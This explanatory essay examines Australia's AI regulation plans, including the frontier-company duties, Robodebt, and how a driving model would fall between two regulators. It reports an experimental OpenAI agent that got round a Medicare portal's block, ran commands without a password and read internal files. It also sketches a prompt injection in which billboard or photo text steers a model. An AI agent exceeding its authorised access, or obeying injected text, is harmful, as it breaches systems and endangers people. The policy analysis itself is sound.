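That September, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) set out ten guardrails on testing, transparency and accountability. The department had concluded from its consultations that the regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. The guardrails would have applied to companies that develop or use AI in high-risk settings, but not to low-risk uses such as planning parcel deliveries. For a specialized model, what mattered was its use, regardless of training compute.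 The department offered three ways to turn the guardrails into law:

- add them to the existing laws for each field
- pass a framework law and amend the existing laws to fit it
- pass an AI Act for the whole economy

A Senate committee preferred a law for the whole economy. iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds* reports that the committee also wanted the law to include a list of high-risk uses that others could add to. The government did not respond until April 2026. According to Information Age, it had dropped the idea of a dedicated AI Act in 2025.

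The National AI Plan replaced it. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the part of the plan on risks, leaves existing regulators responsible for finding and dealing with harm in their own fields. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, for example, oversees AI in medical software. A new Australian AI Safety Institute would test models and advise the regulators, who would tell it about any gaps in the law. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, also favored this approach. Its *Harnessing data and digital technology* recommended AI-specific rules only as a last resort.

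The AI Legislation Stress Test, an August 2025 report based on the views of 64 experts, found that no Australian regulator was dealing with the risks of general-purpose models. Its lead author, Greg Sadler, accepted that the medicines and aviation regulators were best placed to manage AI in their own fields, according to EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). But he compared making Australian businesses responsible for faults in another company's model to making drivers install their own airbags. The experts also estimated that criminals using advanced AI could kill 200 to 1,000 Australians a year. This estimate is a judgment about something that hasn't happened, so it is much weaker evidence than the finding about gaps in regulation.

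A sector regulator can respond to frontier models by regulating the companies exposed to them. In spring 2026, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers, warned of cyberattacks using models such as Anthropic's. Claims Journal (2026) reports that APRA found firms relied too much on outside AI suppliers and threatened enforcement against those that managed AI risks badly. APRA can require a bank to improve its defenses, though the bank has no power to make Anthropic change its model.

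### The Medicare portal

On June 18, 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal blocked the agent's requests for certain information, and the agent found a way around this.

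OpenAI later explained that the agent had run commands on the server without a password. The agent read internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, and ministers described the effects as minor.

The government was angrier about the delay. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* allow the delay to be divided into three parts, counting from June 19, the date of the breach in Australia.

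| Period | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI recorded it internally, by August 12 | Up to 54 days | Closer monitoring of agents |
| From that record until OpenAI emailed Services Australia on September 10 | At least 29 days | A legal deadline for reporting |
| From the email until the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute knew | 9 days | A designated office to receive reports |

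OpenAI emailed its report to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public, and staff didn't see it for almost 36 hours. A 72-hour deadline like the one in the American FRONTIER Act, counted from August 12, would have brought the report forward by 26 days. But OpenAI would still have taken up to 54 days to notice the breach, because the deadline applies only to known incidents.

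The breach seems to have greatly broadened an existing plan for frontier rules. In July, before it knew about the breach, the Australian Government announced national AI standards in *AI in Australia's interests*. The later consultation, described in Mondaq's *Australia's AI Infrastructure Consultation* (2026), proposed safety duties for frontier companies authorized to train large models in Australia. Those duties would have done little about a model that OpenAI trained and tested elsewhere. In November, ministers extended the planned rules to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia and proposed a regulator to enforce them.

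The November announcement included the results of a rapid review led by the prime minister's department. The government has not released the full report but has accepted all 18 recommendations. One of these is to consider deadlines for reporting incidents in which AI agents carry out cyberattacks or otherwise act against their developers' intentions. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the government has also ordered a check of its own older systems by March 2027. That check is necessary because a frontier law wouldn't fix old servers that an agent can break into.

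### Which models count as frontier

Under the plan, frontier companies would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks and follow updated standards (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026).

The government describes frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", which isn't a workable definition. The law firm Piper Alderman points out that the law could still define frontier AI by training compute, capability, revenue or something else.

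Specialized models will probably fall outside the rules, but the wording doesn't settle this. As in America and Europe, coverage of a very large ad recommender will depend on whether the law includes a generality test. The world's best driving model could also count as "cutting edge" if the law compared it only with other driving models, although nothing suggests ministers want this.

Specialized models could also be covered because the duties would apply to frontier companies, which would have to manage serious risks from "their models". If Meta qualified because of a general-purpose model, it might also have to consider risks from its ad model, GEM. A rival that built an identical ad model but no general-purpose model would have no such duty. Parliament could avoid this result by specifying which of a company's models the duties cover.

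The word "current" is also a problem. Today's frontier model will be ordinary in two years, but a carmaker might keep a version of it in cars for ten. If duties ended when the model stopped being cutting edge, the developer could stop reporting faults while most of those cars were still on the road. The law should keep at least the reporting duty for as long as the developer knows companies are using the model in products.

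A proposed criminal offense could apply to specialized models more easily than the six duties could. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the review suggested punishing a company that develops a model which "engages in harmful conduct" and doesn't take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. As described, the offense isn't limited to frontier models, so a court might have to decide whether a carmaker that adapts another company's model has "developed" it.

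The government has also not decided what counts as a serious risk or an incident, what "rapidly" means, how large the penalties will be or when the rules will start. It plans to legislate in 2027.

The final report of Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, published around the end of November, recommends evaluators with "employee-like access" to frontier companies. Companies that train models overseas could meet the same requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Australia would need this arrangement because most frontier developers are based abroad and are unlikely to welcome a separate team of permanent evaluators from every country. But it would give Australia's regulator much less control over what the evaluators look for.

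### Robodebt and everyday systems

Critics of the plan object that everyday specialized systems will stay under the old patchwork of laws. Their example of what can go wrong is Robodebt, an automated scheme that the Australian government used from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed welfare overpayments.

The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and often assumed that they had earned it evenly through the year. Suppose someone was unemployed and received benefits for 13 fortnights, then earned $2,000 in each of the other 13:

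13 × $2,000 = $26,000 a year

$26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

The calculation makes it look as though this person earned $1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, when they earned nothing. The government demanded repayment from more than 400,000 people on this unlawful basis.

Robodebt used division rather than machine learning, so no frontier law would have covered it. Services Australia, whose portal OpenAI's agent attacked, grew out of the department that ran Robodebt, but the scheme would have been an equally poor fit for Australia's new AI regulator.

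A frontier law doesn't protect people from systems like Robodebt, as critics say. But Robodebt was already unlawful, and the government ran it for years anyway. A broader AI law would have helped only if someone independent had used it to stop the scheme earlier, or if it had given the people affected a cheaper way to challenge their debts. The strongest lesson is that laws need to be enforced, especially when the government itself uses the system.

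The government appears not to have replied directly to the critics by early December 2026, but some earlier measures address part of their objection. In July, ministers promised a framework for automated decisions by government agencies, as Capital Brief reports, and a review of how consumer law could deal with AI. New transparency rules on automated decisions start on December 10. These measures deal with systems like Robodebt more directly than a frontier law could, but the promised framework won't help anyone until agencies have to follow it.

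Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has rejected covering everything in one law. In September, International Business Times Australia's *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) quoted him saying that trying to legislate for "every possible eventuality or risk" could drive investment away from Australia. He was talking about the national AI standards, not Robodebt, and the argument is less convincing for government agencies because they won't move their welfare programs abroad.

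### One driving model under two regulators

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model that Australia's rules cover, and a carmaker adapts it to drive. The model has a fault that makes it sometimes treat words in an image as instructions. When a car passes a billboard that reads "Turn right now", the car turns across oncoming traffic.

Under the announced plan, the developer would manage the original model's risks and let independent evaluators examine it. The evaluators would probably look for hacking ability and other serious dangers. They might well discover that text in images can mislead the model, but they would have no reason to test it in a car.

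The carmaker would test the car. Australia's infrastructure department approves new types of vehicles and oversees recalls. The country has also been preparing a national law for self-driving cars that would make a company responsible for how each car drives and have a regulator supervise it on the road.

| | Original model | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests it? | The developer and independent evaluators, including the AI Safety Institute | The carmaker, with checks by vehicle authorities |
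| Who receives an incident report? | The federal government | Vehicle authorities, at least if there is a recall |
| Who can order a halt? | Undecided | Vehicle authorities, through a recall |

The reports could easily go to different places without anyone connecting them. The carmaker isn't a frontier company, so the plan wouldn't require it to tell the AI regulator about the billboard. If the developer found the same fault in its own tests, it would tell the government but might have no duty to tell the carmaker. Meanwhile, an insurer might be using the original model to assess photographs of damaged cars, and a customer could get a bad claim approved by writing instructions on a piece of paper in the picture.

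Ministers have announced penalties for frontier companies but no power to stop them from training or releasing a model. The British business committee wants its proposed regulator to have that power. Even with that power, suspending the original model wouldn't stop cars that store the carmaker's adapted version, and it might leave cars that depend on the developer's servers without a driver in the middle of a trip. The AI regulator should therefore have to consult the vehicle authorities before it orders a halt, except in an extreme emergency, and the authorities should be able to order cars off the road without waiting for the AI regulator.

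The two regulators need some connection if they divide the work this way. Australia could lend testers, require developers to share information, or let compliance with one set of rules count toward compliance with the other.

#### Lending testers

The Australian AI Safety Institute could send two testers to help vehicle officials design a trial with misleading signs. The officials would still regulate the car, much as NHTSA kept control of the Toyota investigation when it borrowed NASA's engineers.

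Under the National AI Plan, the Institute is already expected to advise regulators. It can also exchange staff with Britain's AISI under an agreement announced by the UK Government, but the agreement doesn't provide a vehicle regulator with testers.

The danger is that frontier companies would use up the experts' time. Suppose the Institute has 30 testers who each work 45 weeks a year, which gives it 1,350 person-weeks. Ten developers each release four models a year, and six people need four weeks to evaluate each one:

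10 × 4 × 6 × 4 = 960 person-weeks

The remaining 390 person-weeks would provide fewer than nine full-time testers for all the country's sector regulators to share. If each developer released six models instead of four, the evaluations would take 1,440 person-weeks and leave no testers to lend. Parliament or ministers would have to reserve some staff for the sector regulators, because the frontier work will usually seem more urgent.

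There may not be enough testers. Lending them makes better use of the existing experts but doesn't add to their number. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the people in the government's plan will come from and how anyone will know they can do the job.

#### Passing information downstream

A less burdensome option is to require the developer to tell companies that build on its model about the model's limits, known faults and any important changes. The EU already requires developers to provide some of this documentation. The six Australian duties include reporting to the government and publishing safety frameworks, but none expressly requires a developer to warn its customers.

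Information also has to travel in the other direction. The carmaker would learn about the billboard first, but the developer might be the only company able to find the cause. A sensible rule would require the carmaker to report any fault that probably came from the original model to both the vehicle authorities and the developer. The vehicle authorities could then pass the report to the AI regulator, which could ask the developer to warn the insurer and everyone else using the model.

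A warning that tells 500 companies exactly how to mislead a model might give criminals the same instructions before anyone has fixed the fault. The developer could immediately give the regulator full details, tell customers only what to switch off, and explain the fault after releasing a fix. This wouldn't work well for models with published weights, because their developers often don't know who is using them.

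Companies may also hesitate to report a fault if regulators can use the report to fine them. The parliamentary committee wants to extend "limited use" protections, which restrict how regulators can use what companies must disclose about possible unauthorized activity. Regulators could still investigate and impose penalties using evidence they find themselves.

That is a reasonable bargain, but the protection should cover only penalties. If a developer reported that its model obeyed instructions on billboards, vehicle officials would need to use the report to recall cars the same day. Someone could be killed if the protection made them gather the evidence again first.

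#### Counting compliance once

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies that provide "high-impact" AI in fields such as healthcare, energy, transport, hiring and lending to manage risks, provide human oversight, protect users and keep records. To deal with overlap, the Act treats a company as having met these duties if it has taken equivalent measures under another law.

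For the driving model, this could save the carmaker from writing two risk plans and keeping two sets of records. The credit applies only to the duties for high-impact AI, so it wouldn't exempt the original developer from Korea's separate safety duties for very large models, which use a threshold of 10^26 operations and other criteria.

Keeping the two apart makes sense because similar-sounding duties can require very different evidence. Both a frontier developer and a carmaker have to test for risks, but passing a driving test doesn't show that a model can't help someone hack a bank. Australia would need to give credit for particular pieces of evidence instead of treating one regulator's approval as a substitute for the other's:

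| Evidence | Where it should count | Where it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's tests for hacking ability | A check on the adapted model, unless the adaptation added relevant abilities | The car's approval |
| Carmaker's records of human oversight | A horizontal law's similar duty for the car | The developer's frontier duties |
| Audit of the developer's security | Protection of the original weights | Protection of copies stored in cars |

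Someone also has to decide which evidence is equivalent. If the carmaker decided, it would have an incentive to decide in its own favor, as a company does when it decides whether its own model is general-purpose. If both regulators had to agree on every document, the rule would save very little work. The regulators could instead publish a list of accepted evidence in advance and withdraw the credit when a developer changed its model substantially.

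Credit saves companies money but doesn't make the car safer. Australia should start with the information duty, because the most serious weakness for this driving model is that the people who know about the fault may not tell those who can fix it. Lending testers would help most when vehicle officials had been warned about a fault but didn't know how to test for it.

### How much one regulator can cover

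After Anthropic announced Mythos, Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that the risks of frontier AI are too varied for a single licensing body modeled on the FDA to "get its hands around them all". He also worried that the AI industry or its opponents would put political pressure on a body with so much power.

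This is a strong objection to a regulator that approves every use of a general-purpose model, because judging medical advice, driving, loans and cyberattacks would require most of the expertise that sector regulators already have. It is weaker against a licensing body with a few well-defined jobs. The FDA covers vaccines, heart valves and packaged food by having separate groups of experts, although those products are much less varied than the uses of a chatbot.

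Ball would require frontier developers to be open about the most serious risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and pay for government tests of risks to national security. Private organizations such as METR would check companies' claims about their safeguards. Australia's proposed evaluators with employee-like access could do much the same job.

Australia has not proposed licensing frontier models, so it avoids part of Ball's objection, and it may avoid more by judging how companies manage risk. Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister, described this approach in an October speech, according to a Russian-language report, *Австралия пойдёт по пути техники безопасности* (2026). The government would set a standard for companies' safety processes, and each company would be responsible for finding, testing and reporting its own risks. Charlton compared this with the supervision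 of banks and parts of aviation safety.

A regulator can check a company's process without being an expert in everything the model might do. It can ask whether the company monitors its agents, who reads the alerts and how quickly someone has to act. It would have been useful to ask OpenAI these questions before June. But a company can follow an impressive process and still miss something important, and the regulator needs its own experts to notice.

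How far Ball's objection applies therefore depends on what Australia means by "serious risks". If the term covers hacking, weapons and models that escape their developers' control, the regulator can build a small team for each. If it also covers bad legal advice and unsafe driving, the regulator will need dozens of teams and repeat other regulators' work. The parliamentary committee has asked the government to consider how chatbots that give legal advice, financial advice or mental health support fit alongside the regulated professions. The AI regulator could require developers to report how often their models give dangerous advice, while the bodies that oversee lawyers, financial advisers and health workers decide what counts as competent advice.
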